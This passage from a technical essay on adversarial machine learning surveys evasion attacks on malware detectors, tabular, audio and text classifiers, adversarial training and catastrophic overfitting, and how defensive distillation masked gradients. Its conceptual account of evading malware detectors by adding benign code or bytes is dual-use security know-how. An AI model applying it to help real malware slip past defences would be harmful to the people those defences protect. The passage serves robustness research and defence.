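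| Amplitude of each sign step | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Files that evaded detection | 5% | 10% | 30% | 43% | 41% | 38% |

The steep rise between 0.2 and 0.4 would make sense if shorter steps usually mapped back to the original byte, as in the two-number example. The attack evaded detection for 12% of the files with one step and 42% with two, but further steps added only one percentage point.

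The success rate also stopped rising at 1,024 bytes, whereas in the earlier test it kept rising up to 10,000. Mummaneni and colleagues attribute the higher rates in the earlier study to similarity between its training and test files, but they didn't test this. Their detector had missed 42% of the collected malware before any attack, so the comparison is weak evidence of how a strong commercial product would perform. The attacks also transferred poorly. When Suciu and colleagues tried successful files from one model on another, at most two of the 400 evaded the second model.

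### Feature space and problem space

The number of changed bytes or features does not determine whether the altered program still works. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes the feature space, which contains the vectors a model takes as input, from the problem space, which contains the real objects. A function φ maps an object z to its feature vector x = φ(z). Gradient attacks produce a new vector x + δ, but testing real programs requires a new object z′.

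For software, φ usually can't be reversed. Several programs can have the same features, and some feature vectors match no program at all. Even when a suitable program exists, changing one feature often means changing others, because a new function call may need extra parameters and supporting code. Pierazzi and colleagues call these extra changes side-effect features, η, so the result is

φ(z′) = x + δ + η

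The gradient doesn't determine the side effects. Suppose a linear detector gives the intended feature a weight of −0.5, and the code that adds this feature also adds two others with weights of +0.2 and −0.1. The malware score falls by 0.4 instead of 0.5. If the +0.2 were +0.7, the score would rise by 0.1.

A realistic test therefore needs limits that a norm can't express. Pierazzi and colleagues list four: which changes the attacker can make, which behaviour must stay the same, whether the result looks plausible to a person, and whether it survives ordinary cleaning such as removing unused code. They criticise the malware attack by Grosse and colleagues on the last point, because a scanner could detect and remove permissions that an app never uses.

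The researchers tested these ideas on about 170,000 Android apps from 2017 and 2018. They attacked DREBIN's original linear detector and Sec-SVM, the version with evenly spread weights. Of the 5,952 malicious apps in the test set, the original detected 5,330 and Sec-SVM detected 4,108. The attack added working code from benign apps to the detected malicious apps. For both detectors, every detected app that the researchers' software could modify without an error then evaded detection.

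Attackers had to change more features to evade Sec-SVM, over 50 on average, so it was the more robust detector by L0 distance. But the altered apps' overall statistics hardly depended on which detector they had to evade, and most stayed within the normal range for benign apps. Pierazzi and colleagues conclude that measuring the attacker's effort by an Lp distance overestimates Sec-SVM's robustness.

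This is consistent with the earlier argument for even weights, which gives a minimum number of features but not the work they take. One piece of code can add many features at once. The 100% figure needs some caution because it excludes apps that caused errors. The researchers also checked the finished apps only by installing and starting them, and otherwise relied on the design of their changes to preserve the original behaviour.

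Distance therefore doesn't show whether a modified program still works. One wrong byte can stop a program from running, and an app can gain dozens of features without behaving differently. In an extended version of the paper under the same title, Cortellazzi, Quiring and colleagues (2025) still describe software as a domain with no clear way to turn features back into objects.

Tests in feature space can still help rule out real attacks. Pierazzi and colleagues prove that a real adversarial program can exist only if an adversarial feature vector exists within the constraints on features. Proving that no such vector exists would therefore prove that no real program can evade the detector. This works only if the constraints allow everything a real attacker could do, which an arbitrary limit of 20 features doesn't.

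### One amplitude for years and dollars

Table columns often hold real quantities, whose values have a meaningful order, unlike byte codes. But the units differ between columns. Suppose a lender's model takes an applicant's age in years and income in dollars as inputs. A sign step with an amplitude of 1 changes the age by a year and the income by a dollar. An amplitude of 1,000 changes the income by a plausible amount, but it also changes the age by 1,000 years.

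The usual remedy is to rescale the columns before training, for example so that each runs from 0 to 1. This fixes the absurd step, but it also sets how many dollars count as much as one year. The table shows what an amplitude of 0.05 means under three hypothetical but ordinary choices of scaling.

| Scaling | Change in age | Change in income | Income equal to one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ages 18 to 90, incomes $0 to $200,000, each mapped to 0–1 | 3.6 years | $10,000 | $2,778 |
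| The same, but the highest income is $2 million | 3.6 years | $100,000 | $27,778 |
| Each column divided by its standard deviation, 12 years and $30,000 | 0.6 years | $1,500 | $2,500 |

One rich applicant in the training data can alter the scaling of income enough that the test allows changes to income ten times as large. A report that gives only "L∞, ε = 0.05" omits this scaling, which often nobody has chosen deliberately.

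Scaling can also change which column an L1 attack selects. Dividing a column's values by r multiplies its gradient by r. Suppose the loss rises by 0.02 per year of age and by 0.000004 per dollar of income. With the first scaling, the gradients are 0.02 × 72 = 1.44 for age and 0.000004 × 200,000 = 0.8 for income, so the L1 step changes the age. With the second, the gradient for income is 8, so the step changes the income. The sign step has the same direction under both scalings, but its size in dollars is ten times larger under the second.

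A tester can make the choice explicit by setting a separate limit εᵢ for each column. The best first-order step within those limits changes column i by εᵢ · sign(gᵢ). The amplitudes are still fixed in advance, but they can differ between columns. For example, the limit could be $2,000 for income, and zero for age if applicants can't alter their age on the form.

### Rules between columns, and the cost of a change

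Setting a separate limit for each column still treats the columns as independent, but real tables contain rules that link them. In data on web addresses, for example, the hostname can't be longer than the whole address. If an address has 22 characters and its hostname has 20, a sign step of two characters could lengthen the hostname to 22 and shorten the address to 20, which is impossible even though each value is ordinary on its own.

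*TabularBench* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) evaluated more than 200 neural networks on five datasets with such rules. One dataset covers botnets (networks of hijacked computers) and has 756 features and 360 rules, including a maximum packet size. The attack combines a gradient method that penalises broken rules with a genetic search, which repeatedly alters candidate inputs and selects among them. The attack can usually move an input by an L2 distance of at most 0.5.

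The next table gives results for five network designs with ordinary training. The credit task is to predict whether a borrower will repay a loan, and the phishing task is to recognise fraudulent web addresses.

| Network | Credit, no attack | Credit, under attack | Phishing, no attack | Phishing, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 69.5% | 7.9% | 93.6% | 8.9% |
| RLN | 68.3% | 0.0% | 94.4% | 10.8% |
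| VIME | 67.0% | 2.4% | 92.5% | 49.5% |
| STG | 66.4% | 53.6% | 93.3% | 58.0% |
| TabNet | 67.4% | 0.4% | 93.4% | 11.0% |

The five networks are almost equally accurate without an attack, but their accuracy under attack differs by more than 50 percentage points on credit and by 49 on phishing. Accuracy without an attack is thus a poor guide for choosing among them.

Simonetto and colleagues also found that attacks that ignore the rules can't replace ones that respect them. For networks with ordinary training, robustness to one kind of attack was unrelated to robustness to the other. Part of the reason may be that when an altered row breaks a rule, the benchmark restores the original row and counts the attack as a failure. An attack that ignores the rules can therefore make a model look robust.

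The benchmark's budget probably affected its malware results as well. No network lost more than two points of accuracy under attack, and the paper calls all of them completely robust. It attributes the difficulty of attacking them to the number of features, 24,222, and to how many of them each rule involves. Some of these features record whether a program uses a particular function. If the benchmark codes them as 0 or 1, changing one moves the input an L2 distance of 1, which is twice the budget. The attack could then alter only the other features, such as the proportion of each byte value in the file.

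Simonetto and colleagues chose L2 because it is well established. They note that nobody has compared the alternatives proposed for tables with each other or with human judgment, so there is no clear reason to prefer one. That is a fair reason to use a familiar norm in a shared benchmark, but it doesn't show that 0.5 is a realistic limit for a fraudster.

Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, argue that for tables, the cost of an attack can matter more than whether anyone would notice the change. Their framework can give the attacker a financial budget. In the simplest case, each unit of change in column i has a price cᵢ, and the limit is

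c₁|δ₁| + … + cₙ|δₙ| ≤ B

This is an L1 budget in which each change has its own price per unit, cᵢ. To first order, the best attack spends the whole budget on the change with the largest |gᵢ|/cᵢ. Suppose one change raises the loss by 3 per unit and costs $50 per unit, while another raises it by 2 per unit and costs $10. Spending $50 on the first raises the loss by 3, while spending it on the second raises the loss by 10. An ordinary L1 step would choose the first because its gradient is larger.

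Kireev and colleagues also consider what the attacker gains. A fraudster who expects to make $100 from a transaction has no reason to spend $150 disguising it, even if the disguise would work. Such costs and gains are easier to justify than a distance of 0.5, if the tester can estimate them. Wrong estimates would make the test results misleading, just as careless scaling does.

### Sound

A digital recording is a series of samples that all have the same unit, so a sign step is at least meaningful. The difficulty is that people hear noise relative to the sound around it. Testers therefore often measure a perturbation in decibels relative to the recording. If both loudnesses are taken from the peak amplitude, the relative loudness is

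20 · log₁₀(peak of the perturbation / peak of the recording)

A perturbation with an amplitude of 0.01 is 34 decibels below a recording that peaks at 0.5, but only 14 decibels below one that peaks at 0.05. A fixed decibel limit is thus an L∞ budget that is smaller for quieter recordings. It still allows as much noise during a pause as during the loudest word.

Carlini and Wagner used a relative decibel limit in a 2018 attack on speech-to-text systems. According to Pierazzi and colleagues, the attack took up to 5,000 steps of Adam, an optimiser that adapts its step size. The perturbations survived added random noise and MP3 compression but not playback through the air. A tester who feeds files directly to the model could therefore overestimate the risk to a device that receives sound through a microphone.

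### Text

Text models replace each token (a word or part of a word) with a learned vector, much as MalConv does with bytes. An attack can follow the gradient in the space of these vectors, but it has to end at a real token. Rosenberg and colleagues describe an attack by Papernot and colleagues on a network that classifies reviews. The attack subtracts the original word's vector from each candidate's vector and picks the candidate for which the signs of the result best match the signs of the gradient.

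The rule can fail because the attacker no longer controls the amplitude. Suppose the output for the current label has derivatives of 0.8, −0.3 and 0.01 with respect to a word's three numbers. To lower that output, the first and third numbers should decrease and the second should increase. One available word changes the numbers by (−0.01, 0.01, −2), which matches all three signs but lowers the output by only about 0.03 to first order. Another changes them by (−1, 1, 0.01), which lowers the output by about 1.1, but the rule picks the first word because the second matches only two signs.

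Distance between texts is usually a count. Testers may count replaced words or use the edit distance, which is the smallest number of character insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one text into the other. Neither count reliably reflects a change in meaning. Changing "the treatment is now safe" to "the treatment is not safe" reverses the meaning but replaces only one word and one character. Changing "good" to "excellent" alters the meaning less, yet it also replaces one word and takes nine character edits.

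TextBugger, a 2019 attack, altered characters or swapped words for others with similar vectors. It was tested on several kinds of text classifier, including commercial cloud services. According to Pierazzi and colleagues, the edit distance was kept short, and a user study checked whether the altered texts were still plausible to readers.

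## Whether training against one metric protects against another

The attacks described so far test finished models. Adversarial training uses them while the model is still learning. At each training step, the developer attacks the current model and adjusts its weights to fit the altered inputs with their correct labels. The goal is to find weights θ that

minimise the sum, over all training examples, of the largest L(θ, x + δ, y) with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

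A neural network's largest loss under perturbation is too hard to compute exactly, so adversarial training estimates it with an attack such as FGSM or PGD. The distance metric determines which perturbations the model learns to resist, but a weak attack can miss many of them.

### What the metric does to the weights

For logistic regression, the worst L∞ perturbation lowers z = y(w·x + b) by exactly ε‖w‖₁, so adversarial training minimises the average of

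log(1 + e^(ε‖w‖₁ − z))

Goodfellow and colleagues derived this formula, but their printed version multiplies ε‖w‖₁ by y, which would reward large weights for one of the two classes. The correct version penalises the sum of the absolute weights, and the penalty fades for examples classified with a wide margin. Under an L1 budget, ε‖w‖∞ replaces ε‖w‖₁, so training penalises only the largest absolute weight. L∞ training therefore favours weights concentrated on a few features, while L1 training favours evenly spread weights like those of Sec-SVM.

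### Early results with single sign steps

Goodfellow and colleagues trained a maxout network on MNIST, giving equal weight to the loss on ordinary digits and the loss on FGSM examples. The error rate on FGSM examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise instead barely helped. When they added or subtracted ε at random in each pixel, the error rate on FGSM examples was 86.2%, and with noise drawn uniformly between −ε and ε it was 90.4%. The random ±ε noise had the same amplitude as the sign step, so the benefit came from the direction of the perturbation.

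This was an important early result, but the test used the same single step as the training, so it doesn't show how the network would have done against an attack that takes several steps.

### Catastrophic overfitting

A model trained on single sign steps can suddenly lose nearly all its robustness to PGD, often within one pass through the training data, while still resisting FGSM. Wong, Rice and Kolter named this catastrophic overfitting in *Fast is better than free* (2020). They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, varying the starting point and the step size, and tested each version with 50 steps of PGD and ten restarts.

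| Attack used in training | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Sign step of 8/255 from the original image | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| Sign step of 8/255 from a random start | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| Sign step of 10/255 from a random start | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| Sign step of 16/255 from a random start | 86.05% | 0.00% |
| PGD with seven steps | 82.46% | 50.69% |

The collapse does not show up in accuracy on unaltered images. A developer can detect it with little compute by running five steps of PGD on one batch of training images after each pass. In the first setting, stopping just before the collapse preserved 38.86% accuracy under PGD, but accuracy on unaltered images was only 71.14%.

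Wong and colleagues conclude that training with sign steps from a random start is as effective as PGD training, but their table doesn't quite support this. Sign-step training reached 46.06%, which matches the 45.80% that Mądry and colleagues had published for PGD training. PGD training with the same speed improvements reached 50.69%, about 4.6 points higher, though it took 69 minutes instead of 12.

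### Why random starts help

Wong and colleagues attributed the collapse to a lack of variety in the training perturbations. A sign step from the original image changes each dimension by ε, −ε or 0, so the model never trains on values in between. A step of 2ε from a random start also lacks variety, because it moves every dimension with a nonzero gradient to the edge of the budget. In their collapsed model, PGD found perturbations that tended to lie between the original image and the edge.

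Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, tested this explanation by training with ten steps of PGD but moving every dimension of the finished perturbation to −ε or ε. The model kept 50.64% accuracy under attack, compared with 50.48% after ordinary PGD training, so intermediate values are not necessary for robustness.

They argue instead that random starts help by making the perturbation shorter, which makes the linear approximation behind the sign step more accurate. With a random start and a step size of α, the root-mean-square change per dimension is

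√(ε²/3 + α²/2 − α³/(6ε))

For ε = 8/255, this gives 6.5 grey levels at α = 8/255, 7.1 at 10/255 and the full 8 at 16/255. A sign step from the original image also changes each value by 8. The two settings that collapsed in the table have the longest perturbations.

If step length matters, a shorter sign step should work without randomness. Andriushchenko and Flammarion compared a shorter step with a random start, stopping training early in each case. A step of 7/255 from the original image gave 45.35% accuracy under PGD, almost the same as the 45.60% from a random start with a step of 10/255. The full 8/255 step gave 36.35%. *Revisiting and Exploring Efficient Fast Adversarial Training via LAW* (2023) also reports no collapse with a step of 4/255.

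Shorter steps raise the ε at which training fails, but they don't prevent the failure. With a random start and α = 1.25ε, training worked up to ε = 9/255, compared with 6/255 for the ordinary sign step, but accuracy under PGD was 0% at 10/255.

### Gradient alignment

A single sign step finds the worst L∞ perturbation when the gradient is constant within L∞ distance ε of the image. To measure how close the gradient is to constant, Andriushchenko and Flammarion computed the average cosine between the gradient at an image x and the gradient at x + η, where η is uniform noise between −ε and ε. This average, called gradient alignment, is 1 if the gradient keeps its direction and about 0 if the two gradients are nearly perpendicular.

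In the CIFAR-10 run, the collapse came around epoch 23. Alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, and accuracy under FGSM rose from 43.5% to 86.7%. The model had become so nonlinear near the training images that following the gradient at the original image no longer led to a high loss.

They also produced the collapse in a tiny network with one layer and four filters. One filter had become an edge detector, which strongly amplifies fine noise. Setting that filter to zero raised alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. They couldn't find individual filters responsible in deep networks, so they added a penalty called GradAlign to the training loss:

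λ · (1 − cos(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y), ∇ₓ L(θ, x + η, y)))

Here λ sets the strength of the penalty. With GradAlign, sign-step training on CIFAR-10 didn't collapse even at ε = 32/255. It took about three times as long as ordinary FGSM training because it requires differentiating through a gradient. The penalty changes alignment directly and prevents the collapse, which is stronger evidence that lost alignment causes the collapse than seeing alignment and robustness fall together.

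### Changing the norm of the training step

Mehouachi and Jabari (2025), in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, propose changing the metric of the training step instead. They use the general p-norm step of Lyu and colleagues, which moves along the gradient at p = 2 and approaches the sign step as p grows. They suspect that the collapse occurs when a few dimensions hold most of the gradient but the sign step still moves all of them equally. They measure concentration with a participation ratio:

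PR₁ = (‖g‖₁ / ‖g‖₂)²

PR₁ ranges from 1, when only one component of the gradient is nonzero, to n, when all n components have equal magnitude. The cosine between the gradient and its sign vector is √(PR₁/n). For the earlier example of (4, −3, 1, 0.5), PR₁ is about 2.75 and the cosine is 0.83. In the experiments, PR₁ fell sharply when the collapse began.

No fixed p worked well everywhere. Values of 2 and 4 were stable but left only 20–40% accuracy under PGD, while values of 32 and above eventually led to collapse on CIFAR-10. Mehouachi and Jabari therefore choose p separately for each image, through its dual exponent q = p/(p − 1):

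q = 1 + (τ√(n/PR₁) − 1) / ΔH

Here τ is the desired cosine between the step and the gradient. The entropy gap ΔH is the unweighted average of −ln ρᵢ minus its average weighted by ρᵢ, where ρᵢ = |gᵢ|/‖g‖₁. For the four-dimensional gradient, a 10% smaller angle requires p ≈ 15.5 and gives a step of about (0.95ε, −0.94ε, 0.87ε, 0.83ε). The step still has close to a fixed amplitude, but it is smaller in dimensions where the gradient is small.

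On ImageNet at ε = 6/255, the adaptive method kept 19.79% accuracy under PGD, compared with 0.08% for ordinary FGSM training and 16.49% for FGSM training with a random start. At 2/255, ordinary FGSM training was slightly better than the adaptive method, at 38.21% against 37.94%. Mehouachi and Jabari took the figures for the older methods from an earlier paper, so differences in training may explain part of the gaps. Andriushchenko and Flammarion had seen random-start training collapse on ImageNet at 6/255 while ordinary FGSM training didn't, so a single run at this budget is weak evidence for ranking the methods.

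Some of the benefit of lowering p may come from the shorter step it produces rather than from concentration. On CIFAR-10, a step with p = 32 has at most 78% of the sign step's Euclidean length, and one with p = 16 has at most 61%. Shortening the sign step also delays the collapse. Length may also partly explain the observation that started the work, that L2 training was stable while L∞ training collapsed. The L2 budget was 32/255, about a fourteenth of the Euclidean length of the L∞ step.

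### The argument that L∞ and L1 conflict

A model trained without the collapse resists stronger L∞ attacks but may still fail against attacks under another metric. Tramèr and Boneh prove that for one simple kind of data, no classifier can do better than guessing on average against both L∞ and L1 attacks.

In their model, the label is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each example has one strong feature, which equals the label most of the time, and n weak features. Each weak feature is drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean shifted slightly from zero towards the label. With 10,000 weak features and a mean of 0.02 times the label, one of them is almost useless for predicting the label, but the sign of their sum matches it 97.7% of the time.

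The two attacks target different features:

- An L∞ perturbation of 0.04 changes the mean of every weak feature from 0.02 to −0.02 but barely affects the strong feature.
- An L1 perturbation of 2 can change the strong feature from +1 to −1. Spent on the weak features, it would change their sum by only 2, while the average sum is 200.

Suppose an altered input has a strong feature that points to +1 and weak features that point to −1. It could be a +1 input after the L∞ attack or a −1 input after the L1 attack. The two cases have the same distribution, so any answer that is right for one is wrong for the other. The classifier's accuracies under these two attacks therefore add up to 100%, and stronger attacks within the budgets can only lower them.

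### How far the proof reaches

The proof requires budgets large enough to reverse all the evidence in one group of features. Tramèr and Boneh show that with a smaller L∞ budget (0.03 instead of 0.04) and an L1 budget of 3, a nonlinear classifier can be at least 65% accurate when the attacker chooses the more damaging of the two attacks for each input. The classifier uses only the sign of the strong feature, which limits the effect of an L1 attack on that feature. No linear classifier can be robust to both attacks in this setting.

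Even that classifier fails if the attacker can combine L∞ and L1 perturbations. Two thirds of the L∞ budget shifts the weak features' means to 0, and a third of the L1 budget moves the strong feature to 0. The input then contains no information about the label, so no classifier can do better than chance.

The proof doesn't apply directly to photographs. Tramèr and Boneh acknowledge that their distribution is much simpler than real data. If people can still recognise a picture after either perturbation, the picture still contains evidence for its label, and some classifier could in principle resist both. The proof shows that two kinds of robustness can conflict, but experiments are needed to determine whether they do on images, and by how much.

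### Training against several metrics at once

Tramèr and Boneh generate one perturbation per metric for every training image. Their "max" strategy trains on the one with the highest loss, and their "avg" strategy trains on all of them and averages the losses. The computation required for both strategies grows in proportion to the number of attacks.

Maini and colleagues combine the metrics within a single attack. At each iteration, they compute one candidate step per metric from the current perturbation, project each candidate into that metric's budget, and keep the one with the highest loss. For example, the attack might take a sign step first and then an L1 step that changes only a few dimensions. All the candidates use the same gradient, but comparing their losses takes extra computation.

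Tramèr and Boneh tested their two strategies on CIFAR-10 with an L∞ budget of 4/255 and an L1 budget of about 7.8, both smaller than usual. In the last column, an image counts as correct only if the model still classifies it correctly under both kinds of attack.

| Training | Unaltered | L∞ | L1 | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| L∞ only | 92.0% | 71.0% | 16.4% | 16.4% |
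| L1 only | 90.8% | 53.4% | 66.2% | 53.1% |
| Average of both | 91.1% | 64.1% | 60.8% | 59.4% |
| Worse of both | 91.2% | 65.7% | 62.5% | 61.1% |

L∞ training gave little protection against L1 attacks, while L1 training gave considerable protection against L∞ attacks. Compared with the specialised models, training on the worse of the two attacks lowered accuracy by 5.3 points under L∞ attacks and 3.7 under L1 attacks, but accuracy on unaltered images was about the same. The two goals did conflict, but far less than in the proof. Both jointly trained models were 100% accurate on their training data, so Tramèr and Boneh suspect that they memorised examples instead of finding features that resist both attacks. The L1 accuracies may be somewhat high, since Croce and Hein later showed that SLIDE, one of the L1 attacks in this test, often misses adversarial examples.

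The conflict was much worse on MNIST, with budgets of 0.3 for L∞, 10 for L1 and 2 for L2.

| Training | Unaltered | L∞ | L1 | L2 | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ only | 99.1% | 91.1% | 12.1% | 11.3% | 6.8% |
| L1 only | 98.9% | 0.0% | 78.5% | 50.6% | 0.0% |
| L2 only | 98.5% | 0.4% | 68.0% | 71.8% | 0.4% |
| Average of all | 97.3% | 76.7% | 53.9% | 58.3% | 49.9% |
| Worst of all | 97.2% | 71.7% | 62.6% | 56.0% | 52.4% |

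The L∞ model's first layer had learned to ignore changes to black pixels smaller than about 0.3. This blocks perturbations of at most 0.3 per pixel, but an L1 or L2 attack can push a few pixels past the threshold. Gradient-based attacks have trouble finding those pixels, because the gradient through the threshold is zero until a pixel crosses it. The model appeared to be 78.1% accurate under the gradient-based L2 attack, but an attack without gradients reduced its accuracy to 14.0%. The jointly trained models learned the same thresholding, so they were less robust to L1 and L2 attacks than they appeared during training.

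The budgets probably explain much of the difference between the two datasets. Changing every MNIST pixel by 0.3 has an L1 size of 235, more than 23 times the L1 budget. On CIFAR-10, changing every value by 4/255 has an L1 size of 48, about six times the L1 budget. L1 training therefore covered much less of what the L∞ attack could do on MNIST than on CIFAR-10.

### Recent results

*Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) reports accuracies for image models trained against L∞ attacks and a spatial attack, which shifts pixels instead of changing their brightness. None of the models was trained on L2 attacks.

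| Training | Unaltered | L∞ | Spatial | L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ only | 85.93% | 51.44% | 14.87% | 59.48% |
| L∞ only, with a regularisation term | 83.18% | 51.49% | 34.78% | 58.15% |
| Average of L∞ and spatial | 86.44% | 30.05% | 54.40% | 52.10% |
| Worse of L∞ and spatial | 82.62% | 44.96% | 53.68% | 60.85% |
| L∞ first, then 10 rounds on the worse of the two | 81.63% | 44.13% | 57.38% | 60.27% |

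Training against L∞ attacks protected fairly well against L2 attacks but poorly against the spatial attack. Adding the spatial attack to training with the "max" strategy lowered accuracy by 3.3 points on unaltered images and by 6.5 points under L∞ attacks. The "avg" strategy kept accuracy on unaltered images high but lowered it by 21 points under L∞ attacks, because a low loss on one attack can offset a high loss on the other. Fine-tuning the L∞ model gave nearly the same results as training against both attacks from the start, and took about a sixth of the time, not counting the original L∞ training.

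Protection can also work in only one direction. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) briefly fine-tuned a CIFAR-10 model that had been trained against L∞ on 21 attacks, one at a time. Training on Lp attacks improved robustness to most semantic attacks, which change properties such as colour or rotation, but training on most semantic attacks tended to reduce Lp robustness.

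*S2O* (2026) claims the best accuracy on CIFAR-10 when an image counts as correct only if the model classifies it correctly under every L1, L2 and L∞ attack. It adds a penalty based on statistics of the model's weights to an existing method for joint training. The claim covers two sets of budgets, one with 2/255 under L∞, 0.5 under L2 and 12 under L1, and the other with 8/255, 1.5 and 12. The first L∞ budget is a quarter of the customary 8/255, so a result there wouldn't establish robustness at the larger budget.

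A model that withstands each attack separately may not withstand a mixture of them. Tramèr and Boneh divided the perturbation budget between L∞ and L1 changes to the same image, which lowered the accuracy of their best jointly trained CIFAR-10 model from 61.1% to 58.0%. For a model trained against both L∞ noise and small rotations and shifts, combining the noise with the rotations and shifts lowered accuracy from 65.7% to 56.0%.

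## Checking that a robustness test was strong enough

If an attack finds a perturbation of size 0.02 that changes a classifier's label, the classifier isn't robust at 0.02, however crude the attack was. If the attack finds nothing, the classifier may be robust at that size, or the attack may have been too weak. Accuracy under attack is therefore an upper limit on the true robust accuracy. Carlini and Wagner contrast this with proving a lower limit, which is sound but much harder. They warn that if an attack often fails, its upper limit may not be useful.

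### How defensive distillation hid its gradients

Defensive distillation, the defence that Carlini and Wagner broke in 2016, trains two networks of the same design. During training, both networks divide their class scores by a constant T, called the temperature, before the softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The developer trains the first network, then uses its probabilities for the training images as labels to train the second. In use, the second network runs with T set back to 1.

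Papernot and colleagues tested the defence with their saliency-map attack, which could alter up to 112 features per image. For each dataset, they tried to get each of 100 images classified as each of the nine wrong classes.

| Training | Attack success, MNIST | Attack success, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.89% | 87.89% |
| Distillation, T = 5 | 24.67% | 67% |
| Distillation, T = 20 | 1.34% | 18.23% |
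| Distillation, T = 100 | 0.45% | 5.11% |

At T = 100, only about four of the 900 attempts on MNIST succeeded. Distillation never lowered accuracy on unaltered images by more than 1.4 percentage points.

Papernot and colleagues concluded that distillation made the networks smoother because it shrank the gradients on CIFAR-10 by a factor of up to 10³⁰. At T = 100, 7,908 of the 10,000 test images had an average gradient below 10⁻⁴⁰, compared with eight without distillation. But their software used 32-bit numbers, which lose precision below about 10⁻³⁸ and round to zero below about 10⁻⁴⁵. Many of these gradients were therefore close to the smallest values the format could store, or already zero.

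Carlini and Wagner explain the tiny gradients without assuming a smoother model. Training divides the scores by the temperature T, so the network learns to make them about T times larger. In their measurements, the sum of the absolute scores averaged 5.8 for an ordinary network and 482 for one distilled at T = 100. When T is set back to 1, the softmax receives these large scores undivided, which makes the gradients tiny.

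Suppose there are two classes and the correct one scores 5 points higher. The other class then has a probability of about 0.7%. If distillation increases the lead to 500 points, that probability falls to about 10⁻²¹⁷, which a 32-bit number rounds to zero. The cross-entropy loss and its gradient also round to zero, so the sign step has no direction and FGSM returns the original image. The label is no harder to change than before, because it depends only on which score is largest, and the scores still have useful gradients.

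The saliency-map attack normally uses those scores, but Papernot and colleagues switched to the softmax probabilities when they tested distillation. The original version would have failed too, for a different reason. It treats every change in a score as equally important, even for a class that the network has no chance of predicting. If brightening a pixel raises the target's score by 10 and the least likely class's score by 15, the attack rejects the pixel. Distillation makes this flaw worse because it increases the differences between scores.

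Carlini and Wagner's attacks use the gap between class scores, so a saturated softmax doesn't stop them. On distilled networks, the attacks reached the target label in every attempt, under all three metrics and on both datasets. The table gives the average distance for random targets.

| Metric | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, distilled | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
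| L0 (pixels) | 16 | 19 | 13 | 15 |
| L2 | 1.76 | 2.2 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| L∞ | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.013 | 0.023 |

Carlini and Wagner say that distillation added almost no value. That is fair for MNIST but slightly too harsh for CIFAR-10, where distillation raised the L2 and L∞ distances by about 80%. Even so, an L∞ distance of 0.023 is less than six grey levels.

The 100% and 0.45% success rates aren't directly comparable, because Carlini and Wagner counted an attack as successful however large the change was. The defence still fails, since even the hardest targets on MNIST required changing an average of only 36 pixels, far below the original cap of 112.

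Papernot and colleagues had also reported that distillation raised the average share of pixels an attack had to change to reach the easiest target on MNIST from 1.55% to about 14%. But 14% is about 110 pixels, almost exactly the cap, so the average probably reflects where the attack stopped. Carlini and Wagner's attack needed to change an average of only 10 pixels, or 1.3%, to reach the easiest target.

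Dividing the scores by T before the softmax restored the gradient for the optimiser that Szegedy and colleagues had used, but FGSM still failed, and Carlini and Wagner couldn't explain why. An attack can therefore have useful gradients and still be too weak.

### Six checks and what failure looks like

Papernot and colleagues assumed that existing attacks were approximately optimal for any model. A tester can check much of that assumption with a few extra runs.

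| Check | Symptom of a problem |
|---|---|
| 1. The perturbation uses its budget | Failed attempts end far inside the budget, or many gradient components are exactly zero |
| 2. The loss rises with the number of steps | The loss stays flat, or many steps do worse than one |
| 3. Success rises with ε and approaches 100% at a very large ε | Success levels off or falls |
| 4. Several step sizes and restarts agree | Robust accuracy changes by several points |
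| 5. The constraints hold after rounding | Successful attacks stop working on the saved input |
| 6. A gradient-free attack does no better | It breaks inputs that survived the gradient-based attack |

The first check would have exposed the problem with FGSM on distilled networks, because the attack hadn't changed the images. This check matters most for failed attacks, since a successful one may have stopped early.

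For the second check, the tester should plot the gap between class scores as well as the cross-entropy, because on a distilled network the cross-entropy can stay at zero while the correct class's lead shrinks from 500 to 200. The attack should also return the best point it visited. Cinà and colleagues found that many implementations return the last point, which can be worse.

The third check works because an L∞ budget of 1 lets an attack replace any image with any other. Unless the model gives every image the same label, an adversarial example must exist. For this reason, Cinà and colleagues report the success rate with no limit on ε. (They write that a rate "different from zero" reveals a wrongly applied attack, but they must mean different from 100%.) On CIFAR-10, one library's version of the Brendel and Bethge attack, which moves along the boundary between classes, succeeded on only 38%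 to 43% of images. The attack or its limit on computation must have caused that failure, rather than the models.

Malware tests need more care, because an attack that can only add features can't reach every input. If a linear detector has no negative weights, adding features never lowers its score, so the failure of even an unlimited attack reflects real robustness to additions.

A disagreement in the fourth check often means the steps are too short to reach the edge of the budget or so long that the attack cycles. The tester should also check whether more restarts still lower robust accuracy.

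The fifth check catches the opposite mistake, making a model look too weak. For images, the tester should count an attack as a success only if it works on the saved file. For a detector with binary features, the final vector must contain only 0s and 1s, and the attack must not remove any features it is banned from removing.

The sixth check can reveal useless or misleading gradients that the first check misses. Li and Li's malware test on AndroZoo was probably such a case. Carlini and Wagner suggest a related test that needs no gradients from the defended model. The tester raises κ, the confidence setting in Carlini and Wagner's attack, to produce images that an undefended model misclassifies with high confidence, then tries those images on the defended model. This test also broke defensive distillation.

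### A curve instead of one point

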